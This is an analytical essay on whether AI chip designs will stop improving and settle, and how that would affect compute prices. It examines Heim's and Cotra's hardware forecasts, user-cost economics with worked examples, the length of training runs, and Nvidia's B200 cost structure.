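# Whether Chip Design Will Settle, and What That Would Do to the Price of AI Compute

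## What it means for computing to get better or cheaper

AI chips are processors for the arithmetic of neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators. Developers train the largest of these programs on thousands of chips at once, for weeks or months. Computing accounts for 54% to 62% of all spending at the AI companies that publish a breakdown, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The price of a given amount of computation has fallen since at least the early 2010s, mostly because each generation of chips has offered more speed per dollar. If AI chips stopped improving in 2030, would a company pay the same for exactly the same training run in 2035 as in 2030?

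Lennart Heim, a researcher with a background in electrical engineering, argued in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) that hardware "will first get better and then get cheaper". Either chip designs still have room to improve, or they settle and makers can produce the same design for years at falling cost. Heim took the idea from a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when someone could afford the computation to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains that the forecast's inputs included hardware prices, developers' willingness to spend and the efficiency of their algorithms. Cotra gave rough multipliers for the savings from a settled design and called the hardware estimates "unusually unstable".

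### Measuring what a dollar buys

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. (The EU's AI Act defines it slightly more broadly, to include assignments, which store such a number.) The size of a computing job is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs each second. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. Comparisons of chips from different years therefore have to use the same number format or correct for the difference.

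Price-performance is the amount of computing that one dollar buys. For hardware purchases, it is usually measured as speed per dollar. For instance, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar for GPUs, the graphics processors that became the main hardware for training AI.

A hypothetical chip that costs $20,000 and performs 10^15 FLOP/s (a million billion operations a second) gives 50 billion FLOP/s per dollar. A new chip with twice the speed at the same price gives 100 billion, and so does the old chip if its price drops to $10,000. Heim calls the first kind of change "better" and the second "cheaper".

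The cost of a training run follows from the same quantities:

chip cost of a run = (F × P) ÷ (s × u × L)

Here F is the number of FLOP the run needs, P the price of a chip, s its speed in FLOP/s, u the share of that speed the run actually achieves, and L the chip's service life in seconds, assuming its owner keeps it busy throughout. Cotra put u at about a third. With a service life of four years, a run of 10^24 FLOP on the invented chip costs about $476,000. Doubling s, halving P or doubling L would each cut that to $238,000. But doubling L doesn't change FLOP/s per dollar, so the usual charts don't show gains from longer-lived chips.

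Unless servers, networks and electricity also get cheaper, a fall in chip prices saves a developer much less than the same improvement in speed, because chips are only part of the cost of computing. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the hardware and energy costs of the largest training runs up to 2023. On average, 44% was spent on the AI chips themselves, 29% on the rest of the server and 17% on the network between servers. At those proportions, halving the price of the chip cuts the total cost by 22%. Doubling the chip's speed instead, with the same server and power draw, cuts the total by half, because the run needs half as many machine-hours.

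Both kinds of change have happened, but nearly all the progress so far has been of the "better" sort. In a 2026 analysis of purchase prices, Epoch AI estimates that the price of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, fell from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, a drop of 13%. Nvidia's recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the company's P100 cost at its launch in 2016, after inflation, but it is roughly 200 times as fast (with a correction for number format), which makes it about 37 times more cost-effective. The H100's price drop is weak evidence for Heim's claim, because Nvidia was by then selling faster successors. These would tend to push down the price of an older chip, whereas a settled design would have no successor to lower its price.

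### Moore's law

Much of the gain in speed came from fitting more transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work, onto each chip. Moore's law is the observation that this number doubles about every two years. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, looked at the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. It had been doubling every year, and Moore expected it to rise from about 50 in 1965 to 65,000 in 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The law describes only the number of transistors, but Moore also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth within five years. Both trends continued together for decades, so people still treat the law as a promise of cheaper computing. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Milind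 Shah of Google found that the cost per transistor stopped falling with the 28 nm process node, a manufacturing generation that reached mass production in 2012. At the newest nodes the cost is now rising, according to Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*. The time between new nodes is also growing, according to Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*.

### Who makes the chips and who pays for them

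Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei design AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of them, but Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC, relies on a separate manufacturing chain. TSMC joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive part of the chip, which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. All these manufacturers depend on equipment suppliers, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features.

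Nvidia sells its chips, while Google and Amazon have built theirs mainly for their own data centres, where they also rent them out. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the capacity they use from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and SpaceX, which has AI models of its own, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A saving at TSMC therefore lowers the cost of a training run at OpenAI only if the chip designer, and usually a cloud provider as well, lowers its prices instead of keeping the whole saving as profit.

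The same chip thus has two prices. The purchase price is a single payment for the hardware. The buyer must also pay for a server, a network, a building and electricity, and bears the risk of obsolescence, the loss of value when newer chips do the same work for less. The rental price is an hourly charge per chip that covers all of this plus the provider's profit. Providers rent chips by the hour at the going rate, called spot access, or on fixed contracts, which run for one or two years in the data behind EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026). Even at a given moment, the rental price depends on how it is measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions and $3.53 in the median advertisement. At $2.74, an H100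 rented out continuously would bring in its 2025 purchase price of $26,000 in about 13 months, though that income also has to cover the owner's other costs.

The estimated cost of training a model depends heavily on which price is used. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $800 million to buy. Because OpenAI could keep using the hardware afterwards, they counted only the value it lost during the training run, which came to $40 million with electricity included. Their estimates for large models were about twice as high on average when they used cloud rental prices instead.

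### Four effects under one name

Heim groups nearly all the expected savings under "economy of scale". He says these savings come when innovation slows and companies amortise their costs (spread a one-time cost over more units or more years), and he also mentions learning curves. His use of the term covers at least four effects, which depend on different things.

Economies of scale, in the strict sense, come from making more units in the same period, however old the design is. A machine that costs a factory $50 million a year adds $50 to the cost of each chip if the factory makes one million chips a year, and $25 if it makes two million.

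Learning by doing depends on the total number of units a maker has produced, because the maker wastes less as it gains experience. Suppose a wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints chips, costs $10,000 and holds 50 of them. Each working chip costs $400 if half of them work, and $250 once practice has raised that share, called the yield, to 80%. Makers can also raise the yield through deliberate engineering. Moore wrote in 1965 that it could go as high as was "economically justified", and that this took only engineering effort.

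Spreading the development cost of a design over more chips lowers the cost per chip, even if the factory gets no more efficient. A design that costs $2 billion to develop adds $2,000 to each chip if the company sells one million, and $500 if it sells four million. The amount added depends on the total number sold of that design, whether the sales take two years or ten.

A longer service life lowers a chip's yearly cost without changing what it costs to make or buy. A $20,000 chip costs $5,000 a year if it is used for four years and $2,500 a year if it is used for eight. Newer chips usually make a chip uneconomic before it breaks, so its service life depends on how fast chips improve. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year, in line with past gains in price-performance, and left out hardware failures because they mattered so little by comparison. Epoch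 AI found that, for leading chips since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. If no better chips replaced them, owners could keep using them to train frontier models for longer.

A reader of *Transformative AI and Compute* asked how spreading research costs differed from spreading the sale price. The reply in the comments made the same distinction, explaining that the first saves money for the chip company and the second for whoever owns the chip. This matters for the 2035 training run because the gain from longer service life would go directly to chip owners, including for chips they had already installed, while the other three savings start with manufacturers and designers, who might not cut their prices.

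### What has to be true

The run in 2035 will cost less than the run in 2030 only if chip design settles, demand stays large, and sellers pass their lower costs on to the buyer.

A chip design is settled when it stays in production for many years because a replacement would bring too little gain to pay for itself. Rapid progress could end without a design settling. Chip companies might keep releasing new chips with small improvements, or with changes to suit whatever kind of neural network was popular, and each release would add development costs and cut short the previous chip's production run. Heim saw that settling is difficult for AI chips because AI, unlike Bitcoin mining, has no single fixed function to build a chip around.

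Demand is a hard condition to meet because chips that last longer benefit their owners but reduce orders for new ones. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Replacing a fleet of that size takes five million chips a year if they last four years, but only two and a half million if they last eight. At the lower volume, factories lose some of their economies of scale unless the fleet grows enough to make up the difference. Growth has been fast lately, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. But it may not be steady. Late in 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of supply.

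According to a reply in the comments on Heim's essay, lower costs should reach the buyer because competition "should then drive the price down". That requires enough competition, but Nvidia's chips supplied more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, and TSMC manufactured nearly all of the world's AI chips. When capacity is short, the price of a chip can even rise while its design stays the same. The hourly rent of an H100, which had been on the market for four years, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September 2026, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. This was apparently because companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer chips turned to the old one.

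## The original estimate of how much cheaper chips could become

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 algorithms. It based the estimate on comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs during childhood, or the computation evolution performed in producing humans. According to Matthew Barnett's critique, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022), the estimate gave non-negligible probability to requirements anywhere from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. Cotra then asked when someone could afford a training run of a given size, which depends on the price of computation.

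For each year, the model multiplies three quantities: the dollars a developer will spend on one training run, the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim explains that each grows exponentially and then levels off. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years until a dollar buys about a million times as much as at the start.

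Cotra expected spending on the largest run to rise from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of these inputs with forecasting tournament results. Over those 15 years, computation would become 64 times cheaper. If better algorithms also halved the required computation every three years, which is within Cotra's range, they would add a factor of 32. The largest affordable run, measured in the FLOP that 2020 algorithms would need, would then grow by a factor of 100 × 64 × 32, or about 200,000. Cheaper computation accounts for about a third of the doublings in that growth.

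### The five multipliers

The 2.5-year figure was a judgement about past trends. Moore's law implied a doubling every one to two years until the mid-2000s, but from about 2008 to 2018 FLOP per dollar doubled only every three to four years. Cotra thought the slower decade was more informative, but didn't want to extrapolate it over a period several times as long. An adviser pointed out that Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was a big improvement on the V100 it replaced. Barnett found these reasons for optimism weak, and put the chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic at about 80%.

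Cotra also looked at where the gains might come from. An appendix on silicon chips listed the improvements that seemed possible over roughly the next 20 years, and Heim summarises it as five multipliers:

| Source of the gain | Kind | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | Better | about 3 |
| Chip designs specialised for deep learning | Better | about 6 |
| The industry's R&D spread over longer product cycles | Cheaper | about 2 |
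| The purchase price spread over a longer service life | Cheaper | about 2 |
| Economies of scale, more specialisation and more intense optimisation, combined | Cheaper | about 2 |

Better chips contribute a factor of 3 × 6 = 18 and cheaper chips a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, for a combined improvement of 144 times. That is 7.2 doublings in 20 years, or one every 2.8 years. Without cheaper chips, there would be only 4.2 doublings, or one every 4.8 years.

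Cotra adopted a steady halving of the price every 2.5 years, which would make computation 256 times cheaper over the same period. All five effects together fall a little short of that, and without the savings from a settled design they fall short by a factor of 14. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* lists earlier measurements of how long FLOP/s per dollar took to double: 2.32 years for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, and 4.4 years in another estimate. The five effects together give a rate near the faster of these, but without the savings from a settled design, progress would be slower than both.

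### What the multipliers assume

Cotra got the factor of 6 by multiplying a gain of about 3 from cheaper communication, meaning the movement of data, by a gain of 2 from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Cotra took communication to account for 70% to 80% of the cost of a GPU, which chips with more localised memory could bring closer to the cost of the arithmetic. The 3 looks high. If arithmetic makes up the rest of the cost and communication fell to match it, the total would drop to between 40% and 60% of its old level, a gain of 1.7 to 2.5. A gain of 3 would require communication to become cheaper than arithmetic.

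The three factors of 2 are even rougher. Spreading R&D costs over more chips can at most make them negligible, so this yields a factor of 2 only if R&D accounts for at least half the price of a chip to begin with. The factor for the purchase price is equivalent to doubling a chip's service life. The last factor combines three things, one of which, specialisation, is already included under better chips, so it may be counted twice. The estimate includes no separate multiplier for learning by doing.

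When the reader asked about the two kinds of amortisation, Heim replied that the R&D saving comes from longer innovation cycles, while the saving on the purchase price comes from chips taking longer to become obsolete. Both savings therefore result from the same slowdown.

Because of that common cause, the two savings can't simply be multiplied. If the fleet stays at 20 million chips, doubling the service life from four years to eight cuts yearly purchases from five million to 2.5 million. A design that stays on sale for four years instead of two then still sells ten million chips, so development adds as much to the price of each chip as before. The combined saving is therefore twofold, all of it from longer service life, instead of fourfold. Growth in the number of chips in use would restore some of the missing saving, but the list doesn't mention this condition.

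Electricity also limits how much cheaper computing can become. Heim notes that once chips are cheap enough, energy could become the largest part of the cost. Cottier and colleagues found that chips, servers and networks made up about 90% of the cost of large training runs, and energy about 10%. If the price of electricity stayed the same and all that hardware became eight times cheaper, the cost of a run would fall by a factor of 4.7, or by a factor of 1.6 if only the AI chips became eight times cheaper.

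### How much confidence Cotra and Heim had in the numbers

Cotra considered the hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the report's quantitative estimates. Other inputs were more uncertain in absolute terms, but a little research could easily have improved these. Cotra believed that semiconductor professionals regularly write detailed forecasts of hardware costs, but had not read any of them or interviewed a hardware expert. Cotra thought the report's forecasts were most solid up to about 2040 and much less certain after that. *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra released the work, describes the numbers as "very much in flux" and warns that there may well be errors.

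Heim knew hardware but passed the multipliers on without re-estimating them. Heim's essay came out of about 300 hours of work on a much broader subject, and he was more confident about the engineering than about what the trends meant for AI progress. In a comment under Barnett's essay, Heim asked what Barnett thought about hardware getting cheaper, and said of his own view only "yeah seems plausible to me". The report and Heim's essay should therefore count as one rough estimate rather than two independent ones.

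In 2022 Cotra published three corrections to the starting price of computation, which the Forecasting Research Institute quotes. The 2020 estimate had used the V100, when the newer A100 offered two to three times as much computation per dollar. It had also used the public rental price, when big companies paid two to three times less, and had assumed that training runs achieved a third of a chip's speed, when about half had become possible. Multiplied together, these corrections make computation 6 to 13.5 times cheaper than Cotra had assumed. They don't change the forecast rate of progress, but they show how rough the numbers were, because the error in the starting price was about as large as the whole eightfold saving Cotra expected from a settled design. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an analysis by John Crox, who found that Cotra had also underestimated the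 yearly growth in effective compute, which combines spending, prices and algorithms.

### Whether designs must either improve or settle

Heim's either-or argument does not depend on the exact multipliers. If computing gets cheaper whether designs improve or settle, someone who expects technical progress to halt should still expect costs to keep falling. At least two other possibilities weaken this otherwise powerful argument.

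One possibility is that chips keep improving slowly and never settle. Suppose makers release a new design every year, each with 10% more FLOP/s per dollar. Price-performance would take about seven years to double, slower than the trends above, yet each design would have only one year of sales to pay for its development. Makers might well do this, because a rival with a 10% advantage would take their customers. Heim relies on competition to turn lower costs into lower prices, but competition also gives makers a reason to keep replacing designs.

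If progress slows because each step costs more, fixed costs per chip could rise for years before any design settles, which would be the opposite of the twofold saving on R&D. In the comments on Barnett's essay, a reader who works in the industry said the cost of a new leading-edge factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. Someone replied that factories had also become more productive, which had kept the cost per chip fairly steady. The first reader agreed, but doubted that chipmakers could switch to smaller, cheaper factories once money ran short, because so much of the equipment doesn't scale down. Nobody knows how to build a half-size version of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, for example, and the 42 that ASML sold in 2021 averaged about €150 million each.

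The other possibility is that a design settles but one seller dominates the market and keeps the savings as profit. That seller could also take the gain from longer service life by raising prices, since a chip that will earn money for eight years is worth more to a buyer than one that will earn it for four. Owners would be sure of this gain only on chips they had already bought.

Even if a design settles and competition is strong, Heim's conclusion that costs "will continue decreasing" is too strong, because the savings end once makers have spread their development costs and owners have stretched the life of their chips. An eightfold saving is three doublings, or 7.5 years of progress at one doubling every 2.5 years. Chip improvement has no such built-in limit, and 20 years of it at that rate would give a 256-fold gain, compared with eightfold from a design that stayed settled for 20 years.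 However, some of the chip improvement in Cotra's estimate is also a one-time gain. Cotra described the factor of 6 from specialisation that way, which leaves only the factor of 3 from transistors as a continuation of the old trend.

At one doubling every 2.5 years, an 18-fold improvement takes about ten years, which leaves another ten for chips to get cheaper before the 20 years are up. If there is more room for improvement than Cotra thought, that cheaper phase starts later. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* cites Epoch AI's estimate that chips of the current kind could still become about 200 times more efficient, which would take 19 years at the same rate. The comparison is loose, because the 200 refers to FLOP per joule and Cotra's 18 to FLOP per dollar. But it suggests that designs could keep changing for most of the period in which, according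 to Cotra's list, they would settle.

In the model, FLOP per dollar can rise by a factor of a million. The five multipliers account for a factor of 144, leaving a factor of about 7,000. Cotra expected further gains from unforeseen improvements to silicon or from a different kind of hardware, such as optical computing, which would calculate with light. Any hardware that offered gains on that scale would quickly make the old silicon chips obsolete, however cheaply they could be made, and owners would lose the saving that Cotra had counted from using each chip for longer.

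## Economic theory: how slower improvement lowers the yearly cost of a chip

Cotra's factor of 2 for a longer service life was a rough guess, but economic theory offers a way to calculate it. Economists call the cost of owning a machine for one year its user cost. The idea comes from the work of Dale Jorgenson, a Harvard economist, on why firms invest. Jorgenson (2001), in *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, describes it as an "annualization factor" that turns the price of an asset into the price of using it. Leaving taxes aside, the formula for a chip is:

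yearly cost = P × (r + b + d)

Here P is the price of the chip, r the interest rate, b the share of chips that break down each year, and d the yearly fall in the price of equal computing power.

A company that borrows to buy chips pays interest. One that uses its own cash bears the same kind of cost, because it gives up what the cash would have earned elsewhere. Breakdowns are a physical loss. The last term, obsolescence, applies even to a chip that works perfectly. If new chips offer the same computing power for a third less than a year ago, the old chip has lost a third of its value.

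*Why Do Computers Depreciate?* (Geske, Ramey and Shapiro, 2004) explains how the formula follows from a choice between buying a chip now and buying it a year later. Someone who buys now gets a year of computing but ties up the money for that year, risks a breakdown and misses next year's lower price. Buying now makes sense only if the year of computing is worth at least as much as those losses combined. If many owners compete to rent out chips, the yearly rent should settle near the sum of those losses and the running costs.

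For personal computers, d was by far the largest term. Geske and colleagues compared the resale prices of Compaq and Gateway computers between 1990 and 2001 with what the same models had cost new. On average, a computer had lost 77% of its value by the time it was resold. The price of equal computing power fell by 32% a year, while ageing itself reduced a computer's value by only about 3% a year. Computers lost another 8% a year because older machines fell behind the software. A program that needs a 400 MHz processor, for example, won't run well on two 200 MHz machines. AI training is probably less exposed to that problem, since developers already spread it over thousands of chips. Geske and colleagues conclude that slower progress in hardware would also slow obsolescence, though their data contain no such slowdown.

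In 1995, computer prices began to fall about twice as fast as before. In a talk published by the National Academies, Jorgenson put the interest cost at about 5% a year and the fall in prices at 15% a year before 1995 and 30% afterwards. Depreciation added another 30%, because owners replaced their machines every three or four years. By those figures, a dollar's worth of computers cost 50 cents a year to own before 1995 and 65 cents after. Faster progress made each machine more expensive to own, even as it made computing cheaper. Heim's argument relies on the same effect in reverse, with slower progress making each chip cheaper to own.

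### A worked example

In this example, an AI chip costs $30,000, the interest rate is 10%, and 5% of chips break down each year. These figures are illustrative, but the rate of progress can be based on real purchases. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year between 2023 and 2025. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much, the same computing power costs 1/1.49, or 67%, of what it did a year earlier, so d is 33%. The chip draws 1.4 kilowatts around the clock, and electricity costs $0.07 per kilowatt-hour.

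| Yearly cost | Progress of 49% a year | No progress |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Breakdowns | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Fall in the price of equal computing power | $9,900 | $0 |
| Chip, subtotal | $14,400 | $4,500 |
| Electricity | $860 | $860 |
| Total | $15,260 | $5,360 |

If progress stops, the chip's total yearly cost falls by a factor of 2.8, although the chip is no faster and its price hasn't changed. Electricity's share of the total rises from about 6% to 16%.

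Adding the percentages overstates the cost, because a chip that breaks down during the year would have lost a third of its value anyway. With progress, the exact cost of the chip is about $13,900. Geske and colleagues warn that the simple sum is a poor approximation when prices fall as fast as computer prices do, but here the error is only about 4%.

Methods that leave out the smaller terms have a more serious problem. If chips stopped improving, a $30,000 chip would still cost $4,500 a year to own, but a method that counts only the value lost to technical progress, as Cottier and colleagues did, would put that cost at zero. The shortcut is reasonable while progress accounts for most of the cost.

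For the yearly cost of a chip to fall by Cotra's factor of 2, the yearly fall in the price of equal computing power would have to slow from 33% to about 9%, which corresponds to price-performance growing by 10% a year. Half of the current yearly cost of $14,400 is $7,200, or 24% of the chip's price. Interest and breakdowns account for 15%, which leaves 9% for the fall in the price of equal computing power.

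That is the same pace as in the earlier example of makers who release a slightly better chip every year and never settle on a design. The saving on the purchase price therefore doesn't require a settled design, unlike the saving on R&D, which depends on long production runs, so it is the most robust of Cotra's three savings. Even so, a slowdown to 10% a year is drastic. If progress starts from Cotra's own trend, in which the price halves every 2.5 years, the price falls 24% a year, and that rate would have to drop below 5% to halve the chip's yearly cost.

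### A saving that comes only once

A complete halt in chip improvement would make a training run 2.8 times cheaper, which price-performance growth of 49% a year would achieve in about 2.6 years. After that, computing would cost more than if chips had kept improving, and the gap would widen every year. From 2030 to 2035, 49% annual growth would make a training run about seven times cheaper, if chips became more energy-efficient at the same pace, compared with 2.8 times from the halt.

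This result depends little on how fast chips were improving before they stopped, because faster progress means a bigger saving when it ends but also a bigger loss in each year that follows. As the growth rate rises from 36% to 66% a year, the range of Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval, the saving from the halt falls from the equivalent of 3.0 years of progress to 2.3. Cotra's slower trend gives 3.1 years.

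The yearly cost of using a chip depends on how far buyers expect the price of computing to fall over the coming year, so the saving arrives as soon as they believe that chips have stopped improving. If everyone knew this in 2030, using a chip for a year would already be cheap then, and longer service life would not make the same run any cheaper in 2035. It would do so only if buyers took some time to believe that improvement had stopped.

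Buyers might take some time to recognize a lasting slowdown, because a temporary pause looks much the same. Epoch AI found that price-performance grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. Before electricity, the hypothetical chip costs about $6,200 to own in a year with 6% growth, and $19,500 in a year when the price of equal computing power halves. A buyer who expects a new generation in a few months therefore has good reason to wait or rent.

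The possibility of a better chip raises the yearly cost of owning a current one, even if the better chip never arrives. Suppose that chips have stopped improving, but buyers see a one-in-five chance each year of a new kind of chip that halves the price of computing. They must then allow for an expected loss of 10% of the chip's value a year, which raises its yearly cost from $4,500 to $7,500. This increase removes most of the saving beyond Cotra's factor of 2.

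All these figures are based on a purchase price of $30,000. A dominant seller could keep the saving for itself by raising the price. If customers still valued a year of computing as highly as before, the seller could in principle charge up to $96,000, which would bring the chip's cost back to $14,400 a year.

### Costs that remain when progress stops

*Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, an essay on the Substack newsletter Splitting Infinity, argues that progress in chips will end in perhaps 30 years, after which owners can use the same hardware for decades and computing will become very cheap. This forecast is more optimistic than the worked example. Computing may become cheaper, as the essay predicts, but a data centre has other costs that a longer-lived chip doesn't reduce.

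Electricity is the clearest case. While chips improve, each generation usually does more computing per kilowatt-hour. Once improvement stops, the electricity cost of a given run can fall only if power gets cheaper. A 2007 conference talk, *The Economic Meltdown of Moore's Law and the Green Data Center*, already warned that servers' power use was improving more slowly than their speed, so the full cost of computing had fallen less than executives might think.

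The chip also needs space in a building, with cooling and a power supply. Suppose these cost $10 for each watt the chip draws, or $14,000, and last about 20 years. At 10% interest and 5% wear, they add $2,100 a year. Electricity brings this to $2,960 a year, whether or not chips improve. That is 17% of the chip's total yearly cost while chips keep improving and 40% once they stop.

The costs of electricity and the building limit how far the total can fall. If the chip's price also fell to a quarter, as Cotra's other two factors of 2 would imply, the chip's yearly cost would be $1,125, nearly 13 times less than before the halt. But the total, including electricity and the building, would be only about 4 times less. Even if the chips were free, it would be only about 6 times less.

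The effect on the yearly cost of servers and network equipment is less certain. By the ratios that Cottier and colleagues used, a $30,000 chip comes with roughly $31,000 of other equipment. A settled chip design would not by itself make servers or network equipment cheaper to buy. But owners who replace a server only because it was built around an outdated chip would keep it longer after a halt, so its yearly cost would fall too. Network equipment might keep improving after chips had stopped, in which case it would keep losing value at about the old rate.

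Physical wear matters much more once chips stop improving. If 5% of chips broke down each year, 60% would still work after ten years and 36% after twenty, but a steady breakdown rate is an optimistic assumption for old electronics. If every surviving chip wore out after eight years, its owner would have to recover the purchase price within that time, and the yearly cost of a chip without progress would be $6,500 instead of $4,500. An eight-year lifespan makes little difference while progress continues, because by then a chip has lost nearly all its value anyway.

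Interest also becomes more important when chips stop improving, rising from about a fifth of the chip's yearly cost to two thirds. A company that borrows at 20%, perhaps because lenders consider it risky, therefore gains less from longer-lived chips than one that borrows at 10%.

The table repeats the calculation with one assumption changed at a time, then with all the changes together. The last column shows how many years of progress at 49% a year would bring the same saving.

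| Change to the example | Yearly cost with progress | Yearly cost without progress | Saving | Worth in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15,300 | $5,400 | 2.8 times | 2.6 |
| Building and power supply included | $17,400 | $7,500 | 2.3 times | 2.1 |
| Interest of 20% | $18,300 | $8,400 | 2.2 times | 2.0 |
| All chips worn out after eight years | $15,400 | $7,400 | 2.1 times | 1.9 |
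| All of these | $21,900 | $13,200 | 1.7 times | 1.3 |

Leaving out early retirement has the opposite effect and makes the saving look too small. *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* (Whelan, 2002) points out that computers lose value faster when their owners expect to retire them while they still work. In the first row of the table, after about eight years of progress, a chip's computing is worth less than the electricity it uses. If a newer chip could take its place in the building, the old one should be replaced after about five years. Accounting for early retirement makes chips more expensive to own while progress continues, which raises the saving from 2.8 to about 3 times in the first row and from 2.3 to about 2.7 times in the second.

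A factor of 2 is therefore a reasonable estimate for a complete halt, though the true figure could be higher or lower. Cotra's guess holds up better than its origins would suggest. But the saving requires progress to stop almost entirely, and it makes up for only two or three years of the lost progress.

### When to start a long training run

The choice between buying now and waiting also limits how long a training run should last. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) consider a developer with a fixed budget and deadline who buys chips once, at the start of the run, and uses them until the deadline. Starting later gets the developer better chips but leaves less time for the run.

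If price-performance grows at a continuous rate g, then the computation per dollar is proportional to:

e^(g × S) × (T − S)

S is the start date and T the deadline, both in years. The first factor is the quality of the chips on the start date, and the second is the time left to use them. Their product is largest when T − S = 1/g. Sevilla and colleagues put g at 0.281, so price-performance doubles about every 2.5 years and the best run length is about 3.6 years. At that point, waiting another month brings chips that are 2.3% better but shortens the run by 2.3%. A developer who planned a longer run would get more computation by starting later. At the 49% annual growth of 2023 to 2025, the limit would be 2.5 years. If chips stopped improving, there would be no limit, because a developer would gain nothing by waiting.

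The assumption that the chips serve only one run is doubtful. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a developer can use or rent out the chips afterwards. Under the user-cost formula, the run should then be charged only for the value the chips lose during it, not for their full purchase price. That greatly weakens the case for a long run on a few chips. With unlimited chips for rent, the cheapest plan would be to wait until just before the deadline and use a huge number at once. Sevilla and colleagues recognise this incentive for developers who rent a small part of the available capacity. The largest runs cannot follow this plan, because chips are too scarce and only a limited number can work efficiently on one model.

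Developers did not seem to plan this way either. The 95 training runs examined in the LessWrong post used chips that were on average two and a half years old and gave roughly half the price-performance of the best available. The longest run took six months. A researcher at Epoch AI replied that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the drawbacks of a late release. The researcher still defended the calculation as an upper bound, and expected a limit of about a year to hold as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving quickly.

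Algorithmic progress now affects this limit much more than hardware progress does. A developer who waits gets better training methods as well as better chips, so the two growth rates add together. In a 2025 update, Epoch AI used hardware progress of 1.35 times a year and algorithmic progress of 3 times a year, which gives a longest sensible run of 8.6 months. If only algorithms kept improving, the same formula would give 10.9 months. A developer could then do the same run with about a fifth fewer chips by using each for longer. That would reduce the money needed up front, but the run would still take the same number of chip-hours.

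## Company accounts: research, manufacturing and profit in the price of a chip

Cotra's savings on R&D and production can reach buyers only through the price of a new chip. Each saving's maximum value depends on how much of that price pays for research, production and profit.

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip that first shipped in late 2024, costs about $6,400 to make, with a plausible range of $5,700 to $7,300, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2024 that the chip would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. The breakdown below assumes a price of $32,000, which gives Nvidia a gross margin of 80%. It also uses the shares of revenue that Nvidia (2026) reported spending on R&D and administration in the quarter to 26 July 2026.

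| Part of the price | Amount | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 9% |
| Packaging (joining processor and memory) | $1,100 | 3% |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 3% |
| Processor | $900 | 3% |
| Circuit board, power components, assembly and testing | $500 | 2% |
| Nvidia's R&D | $2,350 | 7% |
| Nvidia's sales and administration | $450 | 1% |
| Nvidia's operating profit | $22,800 | 71% |

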